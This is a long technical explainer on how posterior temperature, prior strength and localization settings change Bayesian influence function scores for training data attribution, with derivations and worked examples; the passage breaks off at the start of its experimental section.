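# How posterior temperature, prior strength and localization change which training examples appear responsible for a model's behaviour

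## What does a Bayesian influence score measure?

Training data attribution scores each example in a model's training set for its contribution to something the trained model does. Engineers use these scores to explain individual predictions and to find mislabelled or poisoned examples. According to the research group Timaeus, attribution also matters for AI safety, because developers now control their models' behaviour largely by selecting training data and need tools to trace how that data affects behaviour.

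*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns an older statistical identity into an attribution method for large neural networks, the Bayesian influence function (BIF). The method takes many slightly altered copies of one trained model and records each copy's loss on a training example and on the behaviour of interest. The example's score depends on how much the two losses rise and fall together across the copies. Whoever runs the method chooses how widely and in which directions the copies spread around the trained model, and this choice affects the scores.

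### One example with slightly more weight

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights, which form a vector w. For each training example i, a loss ℓᵢ(w) measures how badly the model with weights w does on that example. In a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the text. Training lowers the average loss L(w) over all n examples by repeatedly moving the weights against the gradient, the vector of the loss's slopes along each weight. Training ends at weights w∗.

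The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of L and describes the curvature of the loss around w∗. The loss rises quickly along sharp directions in weight space and hardly at all along flat ones.

To attribute a behaviour, one needs a number that stands for it. The usual choice is the loss ℓ_q on a query, an input together with the output whose origin one wants to trace. Attribution then becomes a counterfactual question: if training example i had counted slightly more, how would the query's loss have changed? Retraining answers this directly, but at the cost of a training run for every example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought to modern machine learning a shortcut from robust statistics, the study of how strongly estimates depend on individual observations. They add a small amount ε of the example's loss to the average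 loss and differentiate the result with respect to ε. The derivative is the classical influence function:

influence of i on q = −∇ℓ_q(w∗)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(w∗)

The gradient ∇ℓᵢ gives the direction in which the extra weight pushes the model's parameters. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts this push into a parameter change, which is large along flat directions, where the other examples constrain the parameters only weakly, and small along sharp ones. The product with ∇ℓ_q then gives the change in the query's loss. A negative value means that more weight on the example lowers the query's loss.

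For example, suppose a model has a single parameter w, two training examples with losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w − 3)², and a query with loss ½(w − 4)². Training ends at w∗ = 2, where H = 1. The query's gradient there is −2 and the second example's is −1, so the second example's influence is −2. The first example's gradient is +1, so its influence is +2. These influences are per unit of ε. Each example's ordinary share of the average is 1/n, here one half, so the influences are −1 and +1 per unit of the example's own weight, where 1 means that the example occurs once and 0 means that it is absent.

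The formula works well when its assumptions hold. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on handwritten digits, picked the 500 training examples with the largest predicted influence on the loss on one test image, and retrained without each one in turn. The actual changes in loss closely matched the predicted ones.

These assumptions require the average loss to be strictly convex, with positive curvature in every direction, and training to have reached its minimum. *Steering by Influence* (2026) restates that neural networks satisfy neither condition: they have many equally good optima, and training usually stops somewhere that is not an optimum. For example, if a model's output depends only on the product of two weights, doubling one and halving the other changes no prediction. The loss then has a flat direction with zero curvature, so H has no inverse. *The Local Learning Coefficient*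 (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) calls a statistical model singular when different weights can give the same predictions or when its Fisher information matrix is not positive definite, and counts deep networks among the prime examples. Stopping training early can also leave H with negative curvature in some directions.

A common way to make the curvature matrix invertible is to add a constant, called damping, to its diagonal, as *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) describes. This introduces a number that was not part of the original question. Localization in the Bayesian method is closely related to damping.

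### From one set of weights to a distribution

The Bayesian approach uses a probability distribution over weights instead of a single best set. The prior π(w) is the distribution fixed before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability that a model with weights w gives to the data, which equals exp(−Σᵢ ℓᵢ(w)) for the losses above. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so most of its mass is on weights that fit the data and are not too improbable under the prior.

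Now give every example its own weight aᵢ, normally equal to 1:

p(w) ∝ exp(−Σᵢ aᵢ ℓᵢ(w)) π(w)

The question about the query becomes: how does the posterior average of ℓ_q change when aᵢ grows? That average is a fraction. Its numerator is the integral of ℓ_q(w) exp(−Σᵢ aᵢ ℓᵢ(w)) π(w), and its denominator Z is the same integral without ℓ_q. Differentiating the exponential with respect to aᵢ brings down a factor −ℓᵢ. The numerator therefore contributes −E[ℓ_q ℓᵢ], where E stands for the posterior average. The denominator shrinks as aᵢ grows, and this contributes +E[ℓ_q] E[ℓᵢ]. Together:

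∂E[ℓ_q]/∂aᵢ = −(E[ℓ_q ℓᵢ] − E[ℓ_q] E[ℓᵢ]) = −Cov(ℓ_q, ℓᵢ)

This negative covariance is the BIF. It contains no Hessian, and the derivation holds even if the model is singular, provided that the integrals exist and can be differentiated under the integral sign. Removing the minus sign gives the loss covariance, which is easier to read because a positive value means that more weight on the example lowers the query's loss. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which uses the method on successive checkpoints of a model, also reports the loss covariance, scaled to a correlation.

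In the one-weight model with a flat prior, the posterior is a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance ½. The loss covariance with the query is 1.125 for the second example and −0.875 for the first. The classical formula gave 1 and −1, in the same units and with the same sign convention. Both covariances are 0.125 higher because more weight on either example narrows the posterior, which slightly lowers the query's average loss wherever the posterior is centred. Kreer and colleagues show more generally that, for a non-singular model with a great deal of data, the classical influence function is the leading term of the BIF, followed by terms that depend on the curvature of the individual losses. No such limit guarantees that the two agree for neural networks.

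The identity is much older than its use on neural networks. *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators* (Iba, 2023) traces it through work on Bayesian sensitivity analysis back to 1996, and studies the matrix of posterior covariances between the log-likelihoods of every pair of observations. A log-likelihood is a loss with its sign reversed, and the two reversals cancel in a covariance, so this matrix is exactly the table of loss covariances between training examples. Iba also gives the second derivative, a three-way version of the covariance, which measures how the effect of one example depends on the weight of another, an interaction that first-order scores leave out.

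*The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance* (Giordano and Broderick, 2023) uses the covariance identity to measure sampling variability rather than for attribution. It estimates how much a Bayesian estimate, such as a forecast of the 2016 US presidential election from polls, would vary if the pollsters had interviewed other people. The standard bootstrap requires a new posterior for each of many resampled datasets, whereas the covariance identity requires only one set of posterior samples. The paper's proofs cover models whose posterior settles into a narrow Gaussian as data accumulate, which the posterior of a singular network need not do.

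### Temperature, prior and localization

Two obstacles stand between the identity and a large network. Sampling the full posterior over billions of weights is out of reach, and the user normally cares about one particular trained model, not about every model that fits the data. Kreer and colleagues therefore use a localized posterior, which they take from Lau and colleagues:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w∗‖²)

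The inverse temperature β multiplies the data's loss, so a large β (a low temperature) confines the samples to weights that fit the training data almost as well as w∗ does, while a small β allows weights with higher losses. Only the product nβ enters the formula, and it acts as an effective sample size. When Kreer and colleagues set nβ = 200 for an image classifier with 47,500 training images, those images constrained the weights about as much as 200 images would at β = 1. They justify not simply setting β = 1 by arguing that the number of examples that matters for training by gradient steps need not equal the n of Bayesian theory. They also describe β, more loosely, as the resolution at which the loss is viewed.

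The localization strength γ is the precision, or inverse variance, of a Gaussian penalty centred at the trained weights w∗. A large γ keeps every sample near w∗ in all directions, including flat directions where the loss alone would let samples move far away. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) describes β as controlling the contribution of the loss and γ as controlling proximity to w∗.

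A Gaussian prior centred at zero has almost the same form as the γ term but a different meaning. It would add −(α/2)‖w‖² to the exponent, where α is the prior strength. This is the Bayesian counterpart of weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little during training, and it expresses a preference for small weights that one could hold before seeing any data. The γ term can't express such a prior belief, because w∗ is itself a result of training. The literature blurs this distinction. Lau and colleagues begin with a Gaussian prior centred at zero and then move its centre to w∗, while Kreer and colleagues speak of replacing the prior with the localizing Gaussian, so their formula has α = 0. If both terms are present, they add up to a single Gaussian penalty of precision α + γ, centred a fraction γ/(α + γ) of the way from zero to w∗.

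The covariance identity still holds under localization, because the γ term replaces π(w) and does not contain the example weights. But the derivative holds the existing model w∗ fixed, so it describes how the distribution of models around w∗ would shift if an example gained weight, whereas retraining would also move the distribution's centre.

Temperature changes the identity. When β multiplies the whole data term, differentiating the exponential brings down −βℓᵢ, so the derivative becomes −β Cov(ℓ_q, ℓᵢ). In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove the corresponding result for a change in the average loss, where the factor is nβ, but their definition divides it out. Kreer and colleagues also compute the covariance without the factor. Within one run, the factor is the same for every example, so omitting it changes neither ranking nor sign. Omitting it does distort comparisons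 of size between runs where the factor differs. In the one-weight model, raising β from 1 to 4 cuts the covariance between the second example's loss and the query's from 1.125 to 0.258. Multiplying by β gives the size of the response of the query's average loss to that example's weight, which falls only from 1.125 to 1.031.

The value of β also depends on whether the loss is summed or averaged over tokens (word pieces). Baker and colleagues average it over the 1,023 predicted tokens of each text, as is common when training language models. The probability of a whole text corresponds to the summed loss, so by that standard their effective inverse temperature is β divided by 1,023.

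### Drawing the altered copies

The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), an algorithm that Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, built by adding noise to ordinary gradient training. One step from the current weights w, with a random batch of m training examples, is:

w ← w − (ε/2) [ (nβ/m) Σ ∇ℓₖ(w) + γ(w − w∗) ] + noise

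The sum runs over the batch, and the noise is Gaussian with variance ε for each weight. Each step combines a gradient term that lowers the training loss, a term that pulls the weights back towards w∗, and the noise. Without the noise, the weights would settle near a single optimum. Welling and Teh match the noise variance to the step size ε so that the weights keep moving and visit each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Their convergence argument assumes that ε shrinks towards zero, whereas Kreer and colleagues keep it constant.

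Their settings for the image classifier are ε = 0.00001, nβ = 200 and γ = 10,000. With these values, the gradient part of the plain update above equals an ordinary training step with learning rate 0.001, the pull removes 5% of the distance to w∗, and the kick has a standard deviation of about 0.003 per weight. In practice, they often prefer a variant that adapts the step size to each weight. Four independent chains of 100 draws each produce 400 altered copies of the model.

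The method computes the loss of every training example and every query on each copy, which takes forward passes but no extra gradients. The score is the covariance between the example's loss and the query's loss across copies. Suppose the query's loss on four copies is 2.0, 2.4, 1.8 and 2.6. On the same copies, example A has losses of 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 and 1.2, and example B has losses of 1.1, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.9. Averaging the products of the deviations from each mean gives a covariance with the query's loss of 0.05 for A and −0.03 for B. More weight on A should therefore lower the query's loss, and more weight on B should raise it.

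Examples whose loss varies a lot tend to get large covariances for that reason alone. Kreer and colleagues therefore also use the correlation, which divides out each loss's variability. This keeps the sign of every score but can change how the examples rank.

### Comparing scores with retraining

Testing an attribution method requires changing the training set and measuring the effect. Leaving out one example at a time takes a lot of compute, and the effect of one example is often tiny. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) instead proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it, one draws random, equal-sized subsets of the training set and retrains the model on each. For each query, the predicted outcome on a subset is the sum of the attribution scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes across subsets,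 averaged over queries. A value of 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no correlation.

Take four training examples with loss covariances A = 3, B = 1, C = −1 and D = −2, and four subsets of two:

| Subset | Sum of loss covariances | Predicted rank of query loss (1 = lowest) | Query loss after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| A, D | 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 3 |
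| B, C | 0 | 3 | 1.1 | 2 |
| C, D | −3 | 4 | 1.9 | 4 |

A high sum predicts a low loss. The method ranks the two middle subsets in the wrong order, so the rank correlation is 0.8. A real test uses far more subsets; Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 retrained models were enough.

Kreer and colleagues calculate the LDS differently, so their figures are not interchangeable with those of Park and colleagues. For each retrained model, they correlate predicted and actual losses across queries, then average the correlations over the retrained models. This measures how well the predictions identify which queries have a high loss after training on a given subset. Park and colleagues' version measures how well they identify which subsets give a particular query a high loss, which is closer to the task of tracing one behaviour.

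In both versions, the outcomes come from single retrained models, not from posterior averages. Kreer and colleagues expect the BIF to do well on the test only to the extent that training with stochastic gradients resembles sampling from a Bayesian posterior.

### Settings that belong to the definition

A score's estimand, the quantity it is meant to estimate, is a covariance under a particular distribution. More draws bring the estimate closer to that covariance, whereas changing β or γ changes the distribution and therefore the estimand. Even an infinitely long run of a perfect sampler would not make scores computed with different values of β or γ agree.

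Lau and colleagues introduced the localized posterior to estimate the complexity of a trained network, and they derived the temperature setting β = 1/log n for that purpose. With 47,500 training images, this would make nβ about 4,400, whereas Kreer and colleagues used 200. The values used in attribution work have no comparable derivation, and they vary widely, as the following list shows. It includes *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which computes closely related covariances for reward models, the models that grade outputs during training.

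| Work | Model or use | nβ | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreer and colleagues | Inception-v1 image classifier | 10 | 1,000 |
| Kreer and colleagues | ResNet-9 image classifier, retraining test | 200 | 10,000 |
| Kreer and colleagues | Pythia-14M language model, retraining test | 800 | 50,000 |
| Kreer and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B language model, scores per token | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| Baker and colleagues | Transformer with 3 million weights | 30 | 300 |
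| *From Reweighting to Rewriting* | Comparisons at successive checkpoints | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| *Patterning in Practice* | Gemma 2 9B | 300 | 50,000 |

nβ ranges over a factor of 200 and γ over a factor of more than 160. Some of this spread may reflect differences in models, in samplers or in how each team averages its losses, but there is no accepted rule for deciding which differences are warranted. Kreer and colleagues write that they "lack a rigorous understanding" of how to choose β and γ, and they list "How to choose hyperparameters?" among the limitations on their conference slides.

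## How do temperature, prior and localization change the ranking?

There is no accepted rule for choosing β and γ, but one can calculate how they affect the scores if the altered copies stay close to the trained weights, w∗. Near w∗, the training loss is approximately quadratic, so the localized posterior is approximately Gaussian and the covariance of two losses has a simple formula. Kreer and colleagues derive this formula for β = 1. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses the BIF to check whether trusted examples can explain a model's output, and gives a version of the formula that includes the temperature. Unless a source is named, all numerical examples below are original calculations with invented numbers.

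### The Gaussian approximation

Let δ = w − w∗ be the displacement of an altered copy from the trained weights, and suppose for now that training reached a minimum of the average loss L. The gradient of L is then zero at w∗, so L(w) ≈ L(w∗) + ½δᵀHδ. Putting this into the localized posterior gives

p(w) ∝ exp(−½ δᵀ(nβH + γI)δ)

where I is the identity matrix. This is a Gaussian centred at w∗ with covariance matrix

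V = (nβH + γI)⁻¹

The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions in weight space, and the eigenvalue λₖ is the curvature of the training loss along the k-th direction. The copies have variance 1/(nβλₖ + γ) along that direction, so they spread less in sharp directions than in flat ones, where only γ limits the variance, to about 1/γ. If training stopped early and left some eigenvalues negative, γ must be large enough to keep every nβλₖ + γ above zero, or the approximation fails.

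Now approximate the two losses by straight lines, so that ℓᵢ changes by ∇ℓᵢᵀδ and ℓ_q by ∇ℓ_qᵀδ. The covariance of two linear functions of a Gaussian is ∇ℓ_qᵀV∇ℓᵢ. If aₖ and bₖ are the components of the query's gradient and the training example's gradient along eigenvector k, this becomes

loss covariance ≈ Σₖ aₖbₖ / (nβλₖ + γ) = (1/nβ) Σₖ aₖbₖ / (λₖ + γ/nβ)

The right-hand side is the damped classical influence function with its sign reversed, multiplied by 1/nβ. The damping ratio, ρ = γ/nβ, is the amount of damping. The factor 1/nβ scales every example's score equally, so it doesn't change their order or signs. To first order, the ranking therefore depends on β and γ only through ρ. For example, doubling both nβ and γ halves every score but doesn't change the ranking.

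Dividing by nβ also puts damping values on a common scale. Some methods add damping to the curvature of the average loss and others to that of the summed loss, which is n times larger. The 2024 paper *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* makes this kind of conversion, dividing TRAK's damping values by the dataset size to compare them with its own. In Kreer and colleagues' derivation, β is 1, so the ratio is γ/n and shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows. In their experiments, they set nβ directly, so the ratio depends on the values the user chooses. The published settings listed earlier imply ratios from 1 to about 167.

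The quadratic approximation is poor along the flat directions of a singular network, where it matters most. The loss there may rise with the fourth power of the distance, or not rise at all. Keenan and colleagues therefore offer the formula as geometric intuition and not as a valid limit for real networks.

### A ranking that reverses

Take a model with two eigendirections, a sharp one with curvature 100 and a flat one with curvature 1. The query's gradient is (3, 1). Three training examples have gradients A = (4, 0), B = (0, 3) and C = (4, −3). Multiplying out the components gives these scores, up to the common factor 1/nβ:

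- A: 12/(100 + ρ)
- B: 3/(1 + ρ)
- C: 12/(100 + ρ) − 3/(1 + ρ)

| Damping ratio ρ | A | B | C | Order, most helpful first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.120 | 3.000 | −2.880 | B, A, C |
| 10 | 0.109 | 0.273 | −0.164 | B, A, C |
| 32 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0 | A and B tie, then C |
| 50 | 0.080 | 0.059 | 0.021 | A, B, C |
| 200 | 0.040 | 0.015 | 0.025 | A, C, B |

The gradients of A and the query have a product of 12 in the sharp direction, while those of B and the query have a product of 3 in the flat direction. But the formula gives the flat direction more weight, by a factor of (100 + ρ)/(1 + ρ). This factor is 100 without damping, 4 at ρ = 32, and close to 1 when ρ is very large. B therefore outranks A until ρ reaches 32, where the factor exactly offsets B's smaller product and the two tie. A ranks higher at larger values of ρ.

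C pushes the model in the same direction as A along the sharp axis and in the opposite direction to B along the flat one, so its score is A's score minus B's. This score changes sign at a ratio of 32 too. More weight on C appears to raise the query's loss below that ratio and lower it above. At a ratio of 98, C overtakes B.

Suppose the query represents a harmful behaviour, so that a low loss means the model is likely to produce it. With the same model, data and query, an engineer who wants to remove the example that most supports the behaviour would remove B at a ratio of 10 and A at a ratio of 50. The engineer would also see C as suppressing the behaviour in one run and supporting it in the other.

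### What small and large ratios measure

When ρ is far larger than every eigenvalue, all directions get nearly the same weight, 1/ρ, and the ranking matches the one given by the dot product of the two gradients. *Steering by Influence* describes the same limit for the classical influence function. Kreer and colleagues call this dot product gradient similarity and treat it as the crudest of the standard attribution methods because it ignores curvature. When ρ is far smaller than the eigenvalues that matter, the ranking matches the one given by the undamped influence function.

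It may seem odd that damping takes weight away from flat directions when the limit is equal weight for all. The reason is that gradients are usually small in flat directions to begin with. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) makes this visible by measuring each gradient component in units of its typical size, which is roughly √λₖ along eigenvector k. In those units, direction k has a weight of

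λₖ / (λₖ + ρ)

Without damping, every direction has weight 1. Damping leaves the weight close to 1 where curvature is much larger than ρ and reduces it to close to 0 where curvature is much smaller. With ρ = 32, a direction with curvature 100 has weight 0.76 and a direction with curvature 1 has weight 0.03.

Most directions in a neural network's weight space are flat. Keenan and colleagues computed the full Hessian of a small image classifier with about 12,500 weights and found that 127 eigenvectors account for 90% of the total curvature. A ratio that is small compared with the curvature of the sharpest directions can therefore nearly remove thousands of flatter directions from the score. These may include the directions where the gradients of a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger in the input) mostly lie.

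The ratio can also be read as the strength of a penalty in a retraining experiment. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* shows that a damped influence function approximates the result of continuing training from w∗ with one example reweighted and a penalty of (ρ/2)‖w − w∗‖² added for moving away from w∗. In the paper's experiments, more damping kept the weights closer to where they started, which made the linear approximation more accurate and the equations easier to solve. But it also widened the gap between the penalized experiment and the unpenalized one. A large ratio therefore makes the influence estimate more reliable for the penalized experiment, but that experiment is less like ordinary retraining.

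Experiments with classical influence functions suggest that both too much and too little damping can make attribution worse. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, studied solvers that approximate H⁻¹ by repeated small steps. Stopping such a solver early acts like extra damping, because the flat directions converge last. They separated the result by curvature and found that the low-curvature components were essential for good estimates. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, found that raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the linear datamodeling score in one setting. As damping increased, the score usually rose to a single peak and then fell, but the peak's position varied with the dataset and the model.

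The results aren't always so sensitive to this choice. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) reports tests on small two-layer networks with damping between 0.005 and 0.1. Across this range, the correlation with retraining stayed nearly constant for two of four scoring rules and was somewhat less stable for the other two. These results apply to the BIF only to the extent that the first-order formula describes it. They also don't show the effect of temperature at a fixed ratio, since classical influence functions have no temperature.

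### Why temperature matters at a fixed ratio

The straight-line approximation leaves out the curvature of the individual losses. Let H_q and Hᵢ be the Hessians of the query's loss and the training example's loss at w∗. Kreer and colleagues show that these add a second term:

loss covariance ≈ ∇ℓ_qᵀV∇ℓᵢ + ½ tr(H_q V Hᵢ V)

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If nβ and γ change by the same factor, their ratio stays fixed and V scales as 1/(nβ). The gradient term then also scales as 1/(nβ), but the curvature term scales as 1/(nβ)² because it contains V twice. A higher temperature (smaller nβ) therefore gives the curvature term more influence over the ranking. For quadratic losses, these two terms make up the whole covariance. For other losses, third derivatives add terms that also scale as 1/(nβ)².

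The curvature term made both loss covariances in the previous section's one-weight model 0.125 higher than the classical values. The curvatures were 1 and the posterior variance was ½, so the term was ½ × 1 × ½ × 1 × ½ = 0.125.

It can also change a sign. Take a model with one weight. At w∗, the query's loss has slope 1 and curvature 10, and a training example's loss has slope −0.1 and curvature 10. Write P = nβH + γ for the total precision, the inverse of the copies' variance. Then

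loss covariance = −0.1/P + 50/P²

which is negative when P is above 500 and positive when P is below 500. If the training loss has curvature H = 10, two runs with the same damping ratio of 10 can land on different sides:

| nβ | γ | Total precision P | Gradient term | Curvature term | Loss covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 | −0.00005 | 0.0000125 | −0.0000375 |
| 10 | 100 | 200 | −0.0005 | 0.00125 | 0.00075 |

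Giving the example more weight moves the centre of the distribution in the direction that raises the query's loss, but it also narrows the distribution, which lowers the average of any loss that curves upwards. The shift has the larger effect in the colder run, and the narrowing has the larger effect in the warmer run.

It makes sense to include the narrowing in a score that describes the average behaviour of many plausible models. There is much less reason to include it when predicting how one retrained model would behave, since a single model has no spread to narrow.

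If neither loss curves downwards in any direction, the curvature term can't be negative, so it makes examples look more helpful whatever they contain. The term also adds up over directions. If the two losses in the example had the same curvatures and total precision in each of 1,000 directions but slopes in only one, the sign would change at a precision of 500,000 instead of 500. In a large network, even a weak curvature effect in each direction could outweigh the gradients. However, individual losses in real networks also have negative curvature in places, which would offset some of this.

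Kreer and colleagues point out that the gradient term dominates as n grows. This is true at β = 1, where more data narrows the posterior. If the user instead fixes nβ at 200, adding training examples doesn't make the curvature term fade. The gradient term dominates as nβ grows, and the user chooses nβ.

### Tempering the whole posterior or only the likelihood

Papers on Bayesian neural networks use a temperature T in two ways. One is to raise both the likelihood and the prior to the power 1/T, with T below 1, which gives a cold posterior. The other is to raise only the likelihood to this power. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) studies only the first.

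In linear regression with a Gaussian prior, cooling the whole posterior keeps its mean and multiplies its covariance matrix by T, as *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) proves. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) shows the same and adds that tempering the likelihood alone also moves the mean, because it gives the data more weight relative to the prior.

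In the localized posterior, the γ term takes the place of the prior. Cooling the whole distribution divides both nβ and γ by T, so the damping ratio stays the same. To first order, this multiplies every score by T and doesn't change the ranking. Only the curvature term, which is multiplied by T², can reorder the examples. Tempering only the likelihood divides nβ by T but leaves γ unchanged. This multiplies the damping ratio by T, so the ranking can change even at first order.

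The three training examples from above show this. Start with nβ = 200 and γ = 10,000, the values that Kreer and colleagues used in one of their retraining tests, and set T = ½:

| Setting | nβ | γ | Ratio | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 10,000 | 50 | 0.00040 | 0.00029 | 0.00011 |
| Whole posterior cooled | 400 | 20,000 | 50 | 0.00020 | 0.00015 | 0.00005 |
| Likelihood alone tempered | 400 | 10,000 | 25 | 0.00024 | 0.00029 | −0.00005 |

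Cooling everything halves the scores. Tempering the likelihood alone puts B ahead of A and makes C look harmful to the query.

In Kreer and colleagues' formula, β multiplies only the loss on the data, so changing β while holding γ fixed is likelihood tempering. Findings about cold posteriors therefore don't transfer directly to a change in β unless γ rises in the same proportion.

The distinction concerns what stays fixed while the temperature varies, so a single setting can't reveal it. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) shows that with Gaussian priors, a change in the prior's variance can absorb the difference. For example, the last row of the table is also the cold version, at T = ½, of a posterior with nβ = 200 and γ = 5,000. But varying β at a fixed γ changes both the overall spread of the copies and the relative weight of flat and sharp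 directions. Changing γ in proportion to β isolates the spread, while changing γ alone leaves the data's contribution to the precision unchanged.

A run of the sampler also contains some information about nearby temperatures. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) states that the derivative of any posterior average with respect to β is its covariance with the log-likelihood. Applying the same differentiation to the loss covariance, with γ fixed, gives

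∂Cov(ℓ_q, ℓᵢ)/∂(nβ) = −E[(ℓ_q − E[ℓ_q])(ℓᵢ − E[ℓᵢ])(L − E[L])]

This is a three-way covariance like the one Iba uses for interactions between examples, with the average training loss as the third variable. One could estimate it from the same altered copies to see which examples are close to swapping ranks. But three-way covariances are noisier than ordinary ones, so the estimate would need more draws, and it describes only the effect of small changes in β.

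### Prior strength and weight decay

A zero-centred prior of strength α adds curvature α in every direction. The copies' precision becomes nβH + (γ + α)I and the damping ratio becomes (γ + α)/nβ, so α and γ affect the spread in the same way. In the three-example model with nβ = 200 and γ = 5,000, the ratio is 25 and B comes first. Adding a prior with α = 5,000 raises the ratio to 50, which puts A first if the centre of the distribution doesn't move.

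But the centre may well move, and where it ends up depends on the training objective. Suppose training minimized

L(w) + (κ/2)‖w‖²

where κ is the strength of weight decay. At the trained weights, the two gradients cancel: ∇L(w∗) = −κw∗. The data alone would push the weights outwards, and weight decay holds them in. To keep the balance in the sampled distribution, the prior needs strength α = nβκ, because the data's loss has been scaled by nβ too. A larger α moves the centre towards zero, and a smaller one moves it away from zero.

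With weight decay in training but α = 0 in the sampler, as in Kreer and colleagues' formula, the sampled distribution is no longer centred at w∗. In the quadratic approximation, its centre lies at

w∗ + κ(H + ρI)⁻¹w∗

so each component of w∗ along an eigenvector grows by a fraction κ/(λₖ + ρ). This formula is an original derivation, and it assumes that weight decay enters training as the penalty above.

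The one-weight model from the previous section illustrates the shift. Its average loss has curvature 1 and its minimum at 2. Weight decay with κ = 0.25 moves the trained weight to w∗ = 1.6. With nβ = 2 and no localization, the sampler's distribution is centred at 2, as if there had been no weight decay. With γ = 2, the centre is at 1.8, halfway between 2 and w∗. Adding the missing prior, with α = 0.5, moves the centre to exactly 1.6 for any γ.

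The shift changes scores because the gradients at the new centre differ from those at w∗. For instance, suppose another example has loss ½(w − 1.8)² and the query has loss ½(w − 4)², as before. At w = 1.6, both losses fall as w increases, so to first order the example helps the query. At w = 2, the example's loss rises with w while the query's still falls, so the example appears harmful.

These numbers are larger than those in a typical run. With κ = 0.0005, a strength that *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* uses for its convolutional networks, and a damping ratio of 50, leaving out weight decay shifts the component along any direction with non-negative curvature by at most 0.001%. Without localization, however, it would double the component along a direction whose curvature is also 0.0005. The omission is therefore harmless when localization is strong but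 can be serious when it is weak. A user who lowers γ to give the flat directions more weight should also restore the prior.

Early stopping has a similar effect, because any gradient g that remains at the end of training moves the centre by −(H + ρI)⁻¹g. This gradient can be much larger than the one weight decay leaves. For classical influence functions, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* deals with this by replacing the training loss with a penalty for departing from the trained model's own predictions, which the trained weights minimise by construction. The same replacement would keep the BIF's sampling distribution centred at w∗, and the covariance identity would still hold for extra weight on an example's real loss. But the score would then describe a distribution that favours the model's current predictions over a better fit to the labels.

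The prior in the sampler is not the same as weight decay during training. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that raising weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 improved the rank correlation between influence estimates and retraining from 0.47 to 0.72. But the higher value also produced a different network, with much lower curvature, and both the estimates and the retraining results came from that network. The experiment therefore shows that some models are easier to attribute than others, but not that a larger α would improve the scores for a model that is already trained.

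### Correlations instead of covariances

The correlation divides each loss covariance by the standard deviations of the two losses. Keenan and colleagues prefer correlations because the losses of anomalous inputs vary unusually widely across the altered copies. Classical methods offer precedents, such as *RelatIF* (2020), which selects explanatory examples by relative rather than raw influence.

To first order, the correlation is

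Σₖ aₖbₖ/(λₖ + ρ) ÷ √( Σₖ aₖ²/(λₖ + ρ) × Σₖ bₖ²/(λₖ + ρ) )

The factor 1/nβ cancels in the correlation, and so does the overall length of each gradient, as Keenan and colleagues show. If example A had the gradient (0.4, 0) instead of (4, 0), its covariance with the query would be a tenth as large, but its correlation would be the same. The correlation still depends on the damping ratio, which determines how much each direction counts.

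The sign of the correlation is always that of the covariance, so C still changes from harmful to helpful at a ratio of 32. But A and B now change places at about 11.4. At a ratio of 20, the covariance puts B first and the correlation puts A first:

| Score at ρ = 20 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss covariance × nβ | 0.100 | 0.143 | −0.043 |
| Correlation | 0.78 | 0.62 | −0.16 |

Temperature cancels out of the correlation only in the first-order formula. Curvature contributes to both the covariance and the standard deviations, and these contributions don't cancel. In the example with slopes 1 and −0.1, the correlation is −0.40 in the colder run and 0.26 in the warmer one, although both have a damping ratio of 10. Normalizing therefore doesn't make runs at different temperatures comparable.

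Keenan and colleagues also test a compromise, the concordance correlation coefficient, which is lower when two losses differ in average or variability, even if they rise and fall together. Which measure suits a task depends on whether the size of an effect matters. The covariance scores of 50 examples sum to the covariance between their combined loss and the query's, which is what one needs to predict the effect of removing all 50. Correlations, which can't be added this way, can identify an example whose loss responds to the same weight changes as the query's, but removing an example with a tiny gradient can leave the model almost unchanged even if its correlation is near 1.

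## What happened when researchers varied the settings?

The first-order formula is an approximation, so its predictions about the damping ratio need checking on real networks. Kreer and colleagues varied nβ and γ for an image classifier and a small language model. The classifier's test results barely changed, while the language model's depended heavily on the settings.

### The image classifier

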